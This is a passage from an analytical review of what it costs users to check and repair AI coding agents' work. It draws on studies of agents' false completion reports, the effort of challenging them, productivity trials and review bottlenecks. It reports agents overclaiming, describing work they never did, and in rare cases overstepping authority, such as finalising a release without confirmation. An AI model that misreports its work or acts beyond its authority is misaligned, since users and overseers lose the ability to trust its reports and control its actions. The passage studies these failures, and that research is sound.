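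Random checks could deter overclaiming if the vendor lost money whenever a check exposed a false report, since the vendor can change how the agent behaves. For a user who normally accepts an agent's reports, random checks can also reveal that a new version has raised q above the level at which checking every report is worthwhile.

### Too much hedging

An agent could avoid overclaiming by ending every report with a warning that the work might be incomplete, but its reports wouldn't help the user decide what to check. With c at 0.8, one task in five would be incomplete, and checking any report would save an average of $79.20, so the user would check everything and pay $50.80 a task.

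An agent that hedged every report would cost the user the same as one that reported every task as done, whether it was or not. In both cases, all reports look the same and the user has to rely on the agent's overall completion rate. Hedging has to be selective to be useful. If an agent flagged all its incomplete tasks and half its complete ones, the user could accept the unflagged reports and check only the rest, for $38.80 a task.

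Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much review an uninformative tool requires. Models from four families performed six kinds of document work common in financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or screening names against a list. In the basic set-up, the models only did the task. In the second, they also had to cite a source for each item, state their confidence and decline to answer when the document didn't support an answer. Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items.

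The reviewer had to check 100% of items with the basic set-up and 49% with the second, although the basic set-up was slightly more accurate (96.2% against 94.8%). The 100% follows mostly from logic, since a reviewer with no indication of which items are doubtful has no basis for skipping any. The 49% is more informative, but it isn't a safe rule for every tool. The reviewer would have exceeded the 1% limit in three of the 20 configurations tested. When the models summarised real company filings, their stated confidence barely helped separate correct statements from incorrect ones, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Ahuja studied errors in the work itself, not false reports of completion, but a reviewer deciding what to check faces the same problem with both.

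### Will unchecked work grow?

So far, the cost of a check has stayed at $30. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of doing work with AI is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, so businesses will use more and more unverified work.

They give each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it depends on human time:

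cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result becomes clear ÷ expert's experience

The time it takes to find out whether work or a decision was good varies enormously. A programmer learns of some coding errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether backing a start-up was wise. An experienced person can often judge earlier, but experience takes years to build, and experienced people are paid more.

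A firm automates a task when an agent is cheaper than a worker. It verifies the result only if the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. The equivalent in the calculation above is f × d × (L − r). Catalini and colleagues worry about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cost-effectively minus the share that people can affordably verify. More computing power raises the first share but has little effect on the second.

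Automation may even reduce people's ability to check work. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine versions of it, which agents are taking over. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with their argument, but it doesn't show that the remaining workers have become worse at checking.

The argument is a theory of how costs could move, and it includes no measurements of the two costs over time. It may also undervalue unverified work, because its equation for productive capacity counts only verified agent labour. Yet the user of the agent with a q of 0.1 was right to leave its reports unchecked, because checks would have cost more than they saved. An increase in unchecked work could therefore mean that agents have become more reliable.

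Unchecked work is a problem when moral hazard leads users to skip worthwhile checks. Suppose the user of the agent with a q of 0.8 bears only $100 of the $500 loss, and customers bear the rest. A check costs $30 but saves the user an average of only $6, so the user stops checking. The user's cost falls to $18.40 a task, but customers lose $64.00, which brings the total to $82.40, compared with $47.84 when the user checked every report. With these inputs, checking is worthwhile for the user only if they bear more than $260 of the loss.

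Catalini and colleagues call unverified use "privately rational" in such cases and favour liability rules that return the loss to the firm that deployed the agent. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a formal model to show that the same split can arise inside a firm, where an employee may check less than the employer wants.

### Does AI make checking cheaper too?

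One objection is that AI can also do the checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that agents leave more extensive records than people do, that software can monitor them continuously, and that automated oversight tools could be cheaper or more effective than human reviewers. It adds that agents that take over routine work could leave people more time for oversight, and that more capable agents may make fewer mistakes. Catalini and colleagues accept part of this, saying that tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can process quickly could help narrow the gap.

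The objection holds up well for some tasks. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. When a bounded check exists, overseeing AI takes less effort than doing the work. An unbounded check, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar proof is valid, requires much the same competence as producing the work. Confirming that a pull request points to the right version is a bounded check, while deciding whether a security audit missed anything important is close to unbounded.

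Longer output also takes more work to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a reviewer has to check to reach a given level of confidence. Suppose half of all documents are entirely correct and the other half contain two false claims each. To be 80% sure that a document is clean after finding nothing wrong, a reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. To be 90% sure, the reviewer has to check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. Longer reports can therefore cancel out the benefit of faster checks. The effect is weaker if longer documents also contain more false claims, because a reviewer is then more likely to find one.

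An AI checker also has to catch enough false reports to save money. For the agent with a q of 0.8, replacing the $30 human check with a $2 automated one cuts the average cost of a task from $47.84 to $20.96 if the automated check catches 90% of false reports. That is almost as low as the cost for the more honest agent. If the automated check catches only half, the average cost rises to $49.12. It has to catch about 52% to break even.

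The detection rate may be low if the checker shares the agent's weaknesses. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) notes that a model checking its own output can't detect errors it makes consistently. Catalini and colleagues raise the same concern about one AI system checking another, since shared blind spots could produce false confidence. In the example, a user who thought the $2 check caught 90% of false reports would see no need for a person to check again. If it actually caught only half, adding a $30 human check on the reports that passed would lower the total to $43.84. A firm can measure how well automated checks perform on its own work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes testing the same people with and without the automated checker, to separate what the tool contributes from what they can detect unaided.

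Even a cheap, accurate checker may not keep up if the amount of work grows faster than it can check. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) analyses this problem for scientific papers, which AI has made easy to write while readers' attention remains limited. If total attention is fixed, readers verify a wider range of authors only if the attention needed for each check falls by a larger percentage than the effort of writing.

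A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour on each check can cover 80 reports. If AI doubles the number of reports and halves the time per check, the reviewer can still cover them all. If the number of reports quadruples while the time per check halves, half of them go unchecked. Faster checking is therefore not enough if the number of reports grows even faster. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for the capacity to verify the resulting changes, so the backlog can move from writing code to checking it.

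Kuhle also predicts that as attention becomes scarce, readers will ignore authors with weak reputations, trust those with strong ones and verify only a shrinking group in between. If users treat agents the same way, they will stop using the ones they consider unreliable and stop checking the ones they trust, so a false report from a well-regarded agent will be among the least likely to be caught.

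## How much effort does it take to catch and repair a false report?

A typical false report that the user challenges takes three user messages and about five and a half minutes of agent activity to resolve. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a coding agent made a false or unsupported claim about its work, the user objected, and the agent admitted or corrected the mistake. They counted from the delivery of the report to the last step that dealt with the problem, excluding unrelated requests in between.

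| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Model responses | 36.67 | 22 | 85.8 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded agent time (minutes) | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

A user turn is one or more user messages with no agent activity between them. The means are well above the medians because a few cases took very long. The median is the better guide to how long a developer's next case will take, but a firm budgeting for hundreds of cases needs the mean.

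Even a small error can take several steps to fix. When an agent reported 14 pending tasks instead of 10, the user asked how the number had jumped. The agent listed the files, recounted them and corrected the total in the project's status file. The correction then went into a pull request, and the user downloaded the updated version. Explaining the error in the chat would not have been enough, because later work might rely on the status file.

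### What the minutes measure

The recorded 12.71 minutes covers only the time when the model was responding or a tool was running. It includes waits, such as for slow tests to finish, when the user may have been doing something else. It leaves out the gap between the agent's output and the user's next message, when the user reads the report, tries the software and types a reply. In one case, the user spent this uncounted time rebuilding the program and testing it on new data before reporting that it was "broken still".

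The figure therefore does not measure human labour, and the true amount could be higher or lower. Timing data were also missing or unusable for some of the activity in 28 of the 286 cases.

Nor is all of the follow-up due to the false claim, since it includes finishing or repairing whatever the agent had left undone.

### Dissatisfied users

Yang and colleagues also used a language model to label the emotion in 849 user messages from these cases, then reviewed the labels. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of the messages, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages drawn at random from other sessions.

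Part of that gap is inevitable because every case begins with an objection. Users were dissatisfied in 139 (74%) of the 188 messages that first challenged a report. Without these messages, the rate falls to 30.71%, still well above the comparison sample's, so users evidently stayed annoyed while the agent was fixing the problem.

The comparison can't show that the false report caused the annoyance. The random messages included some sent while the software was working, and a user with broken software may be just as irritated after an honest report. A fairer test would compare users who faced the same failure, some given a false report and some a true one. Several messages often came from the same session, so the samples contain less independent evidence than their size suggests.

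### Damage and resolution

In 90.50% of the 16,118 breakdowns that Tang and colleagues studied, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused easily reversible damage to the code or system. Only 11 cases (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent overstepping its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation.

A false report can be alarming even when it is classed under "effort and trust". One developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the necessary column. This case counts as a loss of only effort and trust because the false report itself damaged nothing and the developer found the fault straight away.

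The severity labels are rough. Those assigned by the language model matched human experts' labels on 64% of a test sample. When the team repeated the analysis with a second model, the two sets of labels differed mainly on whether a case involved wasted effort or easily reversed damage. Hard-to-reverse damage was rare in both sets.

Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.33% of breakdowns. Some of the others may also have been fixed, because developers tend to report failures but move on without comment when something works. In 91.49% of the visible resolutions, the developer explicitly corrected the agent, which then fixed the problem. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%.

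The data would usually leave out an error that the agent fixed before anyone complained, so it doesn't show that agents almost never correct their own errors.

These rates cover every kind of breakdown, and fewer than a quarter of the breakdowns involved false reports. The rates also vary by type of breakdown. Agents corrected themselves in 20.21% of the visible resolutions that involved malformed commands, probably because an error message exposed the problem immediately. A false report produces no error message, so agents may correct false reports less often than they correct breakdowns on average.

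### Correction is routine

Users correct agents so often that it is hard to separate the effort caused by false reports from ordinary supervision. *SWE-chat* has grown to almost 18,000 sessions since the studies above drew on it. In its Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, or 50.2% counting the times they interrupted the agent mid-task. Much of the pushback is unrelated to false reports, since it includes supplying a missing detail or asking for a different approach.

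About 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits, the saved versions of a project, up from 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the data. The largest part of the lost code was code that people decided not to keep. Developers may discard code that the agent described accurately, so the discarded share doesn't measure overclaiming either.

Survival was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, compared with 55.9% in those where the person and agent shared the work. The agent's code may have been better in the first group, or users may have looked at it less closely. Any measure of repair effort has the same ambiguity, since a user who never checks the work will make few repairs.

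### Why repairs take several turns

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two reasons why reviewing an agent's work takes so long. They have to review the code again after every fix, because the agent may have changed other things as well. They also have to understand code they didn't write. One developer who wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code fitted together.

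Some effort comes before the agent starts. Developers wrote standing instructions, agreed a plan with the agent and split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately, partly to reduce later checking and repair. Conversation logs can't show how much of this preparation was due to past false reports. Few of the developers watched agents as they worked. One tried to redirect an agent partway through, but the agent didn't recover, and the developer had to rewrite the prompt and start again.

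The developers checked some jobs more closely than others. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or skimmed its summary of the changes. These shortcuts save time when a report is true but are poor at catching false ones, because a plan or summary can describe work the agent never did.

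The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Reviewing longer jobs may take more effort.

### Delays to pull requests

False descriptions are also associated with delays. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests written by five agents. They used a scoring formula to flag 406 whose descriptions matched the code poorly. Projects accepted 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The flagged requests that were accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the other accepted requests.

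Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request, but this is elapsed time, which can include hours when nobody is working on the request, such as overnight. The flagged requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others.

One agent also accounts for much of the acceptance gap. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and projects accepted only eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged requests and 82% for the others. Poor descriptions were still linked to worse outcomes after the team controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the study can't show that the descriptions caused the outcomes.

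Two reviewers sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. Of these, 45.4% were overclaims, describing changes that the code did not contain. Others left out significant changes or consisted of placeholder text.

### The false reports nobody noticed

Yang and colleagues could trace only the cases that users challenged and agents conceded, and including the missing cases could raise or lower the average effort. It may take less effort than average to fix a small error without telling the agent, and more to argue with an agent that never concedes.

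*SWE-chat* also doesn't capture any sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, and it calculates how much this could lower the average success score, which is 73.2 out of 100 for the sessions it does capture. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

The most important gap is the false reports that users believed, because the logs don't record any losses that followed.

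Evidence from ordinary chatbots suggests that silent failures are common. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that contained a failure, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Many of these conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to object. In longer conversations, the share was 50%.

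These chats did not involve agents, and some users may have noticed the problem and left. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same opening messages, the models failed far less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. Neither percentage applies directly to agents' status reports, but both suggest that counting complaints could miss a large share of false reports.

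### What a challenged report costs

A rough estimate in money needs some assumptions, because none of these studies measured the user's working time. The cost of one challenged report is:

cost = (turns × user's minutes per turn + minutes spent waiting) × hourly rate ÷ 60 + turns × computation per turn

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used coding agents. At list prices, the computation for each request cost $1.01 on average, with a median of $0.33. A request involved about 8.8 model calls on average, close to the 8.5 responses per user turn in the false-report cases, so a turn in those cases should cost roughly the same.

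All inputs except the number of turns and the agent's running time are assumptions. A developer's time costs $100 an hour. The user spends two minutes on each turn in the low case and five minutes in the other two cases. The user does other work while the agent runs, except in the high case, where they wait throughout. The first objection counts as one of the turns.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
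| User turns | 3 (median) | 4.29 (mean) | 9 (90th percentile) |
| User's time, including waits | 6 minutes | 21.5 minutes | 77.3 minutes |
| Labour | $10.00 | $35.75 | $128.85 |
| Computation | $0.99 | $4.33 | $9.09 |
| Total | $10.99 | $40.08 | $137.94 |

Labour makes up most of the cost in all three estimates, so they depend heavily on the minutes per turn, which is the least certain input. At ten minutes per turn instead of five, the middle estimate rises to $75.83. The high estimate is also approximate, because the cases with the most turns were not necessarily the ones with the longest agent time.

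The false claim itself may account for only a small part of the total. If an honest report would have saved the user only the one turn it took to discover the problem, the false claim added $9.34 in the middle case, and the remaining $30.74 was for work that was unfinished anyway. The claim would account for more if it also led the user to look for the fault in the wrong place.

A firm can't calculate its total cost by multiplying $40.08 by the number of false reports, because users don't challenge all of them. Suppose 37 of 100 reports contain a false claim, in line with the rate in ordinary coding sessions, and users challenge ten of those 37. Handling those ten costs about $400. The other 27 add nothing to the repair bill. Some of their errors may be trivial, but others may lead to losses much larger than $400. The $400 also excludes the time users spent checking the 63 accurate reports.

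## What do productivity and rework studies say about the total burden?

Studies of total working time include both checking and repair, because they cover everything a person does between starting a task and finishing it. They also include time lost to bad code and slow tools, so false reports cause only part of the burden they measure.

### METR's measurements

The best-known study is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor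 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. That estimate was off by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

These developers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code, small new projects or later models.

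METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If AI saves little time on most tasks and a great deal on a few, and developers withhold those few, a trial will show almost no gain.

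METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The larger speed-up on those tasks fits METR's concern about the missing tasks.

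From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median answers were that AI made their tasks three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. The speed and value gains can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer without AI but that the project barely needed.

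METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown among different developers.

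The newest result comes from METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot can't update the original 19% figure because it had no group working without AI.

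### Time spent reviewing and cleaning up

In the first trial, Becker and colleagues also labelled recordings of developers' screens in steps of about ten seconds. In 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, a measure closer to the burden of overclaiming.

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, including nearly 11 minutes of review and clean-up. Review and clean-up could therefore account for a little over half of the 19-minute slowdown, but not the remaining 8 minutes or so.

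The 9% does not cover all the effort that went into unreliable output. Testing and debugging have a separate label. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time requesting and waiting for code that they threw away. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the code by hand.

All the developers said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line. Developers who read every line don't rely much on an agent's status report, so the 9% may not reflect how users who do rely on it divide their time.

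### A survey of office workers

Workday (2026), which sells workplace software, published a broader survey in January. Hanover Research questioned 3,200 full-time employees who actively used AI and worked at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these, 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. Nearly 40% of the time saved went on rework, which Workday defines to include correcting errors, rewriting content and verifying output. Only 14% of employees consistently got clear, positive net results from AI.

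Taken literally, these figures still imply a gain. An employee who saved five hours a week and spent two of them on rework would be three hours ahead. The 14% is the share of people who benefit clearly and consistently, so the other 86% don't necessarily lose time.

The time figures are employees' own estimates, and the METR trial showed how far off such estimates can be. Workday also has a commercial interest in the result. In its press release, it blames the rework on "one-size-fits-all AI tools" and presents its own products as the alternative. The survey covers AI tools in general, so a large share of the rework may involve chatbot text that came with no report of completed work.

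### Code that passes tests but fails review

Reviewers can reject work even when the agent's report about it is true. METR (2026) showed this with patches (proposed code changes) for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects and automated tests grade the results. Four maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches and decided whether they would accept them. Five models wrote the patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

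Maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without revealing who had written any of the patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. METR therefore scored each model relative to that baseline, so a model whose patches were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated tests.

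Maintainers rejected patches for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem. Only some of these rejections would involve an overclaim, since a maintainer can reject verbose code even if the agent truthfully reported that the tests passed. METR judged the patches, not the agents' reports, so the rejected half doesn't show how often agents reported falsely.

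The agents had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models are also old now, although newer ones still fall short on some kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

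### What happens after the code is accepted

If a false report gets through review, someone may later have to rewrite or remove the code. Researchers call repeated changes to recent code "churn", and a "revert" undoes an accepted change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares churn and reverts for five agents and for human developers in popular public projects. It covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and follows the accepted ones for 90 days.

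| Author of the pull request | Share reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human developers | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human developers, in opposite directions. None of the agents had more churn per changed line than the humans did.

Low revert rates don't show that the agents' reports were accurate. Projects rejected nearly all of the Copilot pull requests that Gong and colleagues had flagged for misleading descriptions, so most of those were never merged and could not be reverted. Developers may also have given agents easier tasks. The churn measure favours large pull requests, because it counts later changes to only one file and divides them by the size of the whole pull request. The median Claude Code pull request had 495 changed lines, compared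 with 52 for humans, which may help explain why its churn looked low.

Other research on churn is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which agent-written code churned more than human code, and a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI than on code written without it.

Their own study follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. By then, the average developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had risen 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

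The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-written pull requests that people did review took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable requests without AI.

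Reverts and follow-up fixes did not become more common. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up, because neither measure captures every defect or any long-term maintenance problems. The figures could mean that the automated reviewers did a good job, or that defects went unnoticed because people looked at less of the code. Either way, a study that measured only repair work would find no increase in the burden at this company, even though the load on each reviewer had doubled.

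*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. The number of completed work items did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. False descriptions of the code could lengthen reviews, but so could ordinary bugs or code that was hard to follow.

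### Can the gains still be large?

The burden of checking doesn't rule out a large net gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output of pull requests by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Their estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method. They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces or working longer hours. Pull requests had become larger, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. But the company placed no limits on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so most firms should expect a smaller gain.

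Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project, using AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% represents only two of 101 working days, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Epoch AI calls its estimates an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

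Anthropic also shows signs of large gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that an eightfold increase in the code accepted there each day implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which studies of review and rework call into question.

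METR also assessed progress at Anthropic as a whole and found that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment measures how fast the models improve, so it provides little evidence of how much time staff spend checking agents' work.

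Even if the gains are this large, false reports can still waste a lot of time. Suppose an agent cuts a ten-hour job to five hours of human work, one of which goes on finding and dealing with a false report. The user is twice as productive as before, but with an accurate report the job would have taken four hours, making the user two and a half times as productive. The lost hour is 20% of the five hours, whereas it would be about 11% if the agent had cut the job only to nine. As agents get faster, the same amount of checking takes up a larger share of the time people still spend on the task.

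### How much of the burden comes from false reports?

None of these studies separates the effect of false reports from that of plain errors. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reporting in 22.58% of the breakdowns that developers objected to, and Workday's respondents lost nearly 40% of their saved time to rework. Multiplying the two suggests that false reports waste about 9% of the time AI saves, but this estimate is unreliable because the first figure is a share of breakdowns, not of time spent on rework.

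That calculation is wrong for several reasons. The 22.58% is a share of breakdowns, not hours, and a breakdown that involves a false report may take much more or less time than average. Many of those breakdowns also involved another problem that would have needed fixing anyway. The two studies cover different people doing different work. The calculation also leaves out the time spent checking accurate reports.

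Plain errors probably account for most of the repair work, because someone has to fix faulty code however the agent describes it. False reports probably matter more for checking than for repair, but people would still have to do some checking if agents were honest, because an agent can make a mistake that leaves no sign in its records. Neither the 9% of time in the METR trial nor the 40% in Workday's survey measures how much of the checking would remain.

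### An experiment that could separate them

To isolate the effect of false reports, researchers would have to keep the work the same and change only the report. They could save the files from a set of agent runs, some complete and some not. They would then write two reports for each incomplete run, one that overclaims and one that accurately describes what is missing. Complete runs would need only one report, because an accurate report would already say the work was done.

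The researchers would randomly assign participants to two groups. Both groups would receive the same files and have to bring every task to an acceptable standard, but one would get overclaiming reports for the incomplete runs and the other would get accurate ones. Participants would stay in the same group for dozens of tasks, because people need time to learn how far they can trust an agent. The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look for 100 tasks, 80 of them complete.

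| Participants' time per 100 tasks | Accurate reports | Overclaiming reports |
|---|---|---|
| 80 complete tasks | 320 minutes (4 each) | 800 minutes (10 each) |
| 20 incomplete tasks | 600 minutes (30 each) | 900 minutes (45 each) |
| Total | 920 minutes | 1,700 minutes |

In this example, false reports add 780 minutes, or 46% of the second group's time. Of that, 300 minutes come from the incomplete tasks, where participants have to find the gap as well as fix it. The other 480 minutes come from complete tasks, where both groups received identical reports but the second group spends longer only because it has learned to distrust the agent. A study that examined only the tasks with false reports would miss those 480 minutes.

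Measuring only time would be misleading, however, because a participant who believes a false report and moves on immediately spends almost no time on the task. Overclaiming could then seem to add little work or even save time. The researchers would also have to inspect the final work for remaining gaps and either report these alongside the time or assign a cost to each one.

The design avoids the recruitment problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI. METR lists fixed tasks among its options for future studies and used them in its November pilot. But the pilot compared users of two different models, and such a comparison would not isolate the effect of false reports, because the models would differ in ability as well as honesty.

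The experiment would still be difficult to run. If the researchers warned participants that some reports might be false, participants would probably check more than usual, so both groups would have to receive the same warning. Assigning people instead of tasks to each group would also make the results less precise for a given number of tasks, so the study would need many more participants than the 16 in METR's first trial. The study would miss any harm that appears months later, and it would not measure the burden on a reviewer or colleague who receives the work next unless the researchers included those people.

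## Why does the checking often fall on someone other than the person who used the agent?

The person who hands a task to an agent keeps the time saved, but a colleague, a reviewer or the employer may bear much of the loss if the result is bad. The agent's user may therefore check the work less than everyone else would like, even if they know exactly how reliable the agent is. Huang and colleagues use a model of one worker and one employer to show how this happens.

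### What the worker weighs up

The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and accept the result, or delegate it and check. If a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The worker picks the option with the highest value of:

U_W = b_W × p − ℓ_W × (1 − p) − k

Here p is the chance that the task succeeds, b_W is the worker's benefit from success, ℓ_W is the worker's loss from failure, and k is the cost of the worker's effort. The same choice is worth this much to the employer:

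U_I = b_I × p − ℓ_I × (1 − p) − ξ × k

The employer usually has more at stake than the worker in whether the work succeeds or fails. Part of the worker's effort also costs the employer something, for example through pay. The employer sees the result but doesn't control how the worker produces it.

If the worker delegates, the chance of success is:

p = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

The AI gets the task right with probability p_a. If it gets it wrong, the worker catches the error with probability φ and then redoes the task successfully with probability p_w. In the main example, φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's checking skill and s, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the effort put into the check.

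Huang and colleagues chose these default values to make the conflict visible, not from measurements:

| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the task succeeds | 8 | 14 |
| Loss if the task fails | 6 | 12 |
| Cost of each unit of the worker's effort | 1 | 0.3 |

The AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and costs nothing to run. The worker succeeds at 75%, and a full check takes one unit of effort. A worker who needs 2.5 units to do the task by hand and has a checking skill of 0.1 catches only one AI error in six, even with a full check.

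| Worker's choice | Chance of success | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | 75.0% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegate without checking | 65.0% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegate and check fully | 69.4% | 2.57 | 5.69 |

Delegating without a check gives the worker 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.10, which is 1.10 more than doing the task by hand. The employer loses 1.85. Checking would take the worker one unit of effort and gain them less than half a unit, so the worker in this example doesn't skip it out of laziness or misinformation.

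### Why small differences in skill matter so much

The worker's gain from delegating is the same for every task, so the best choice is to delegate everything if the gain is even slightly positive and nothing if it is slightly negative. A tiny change in skill can therefore switch a worker between the two.

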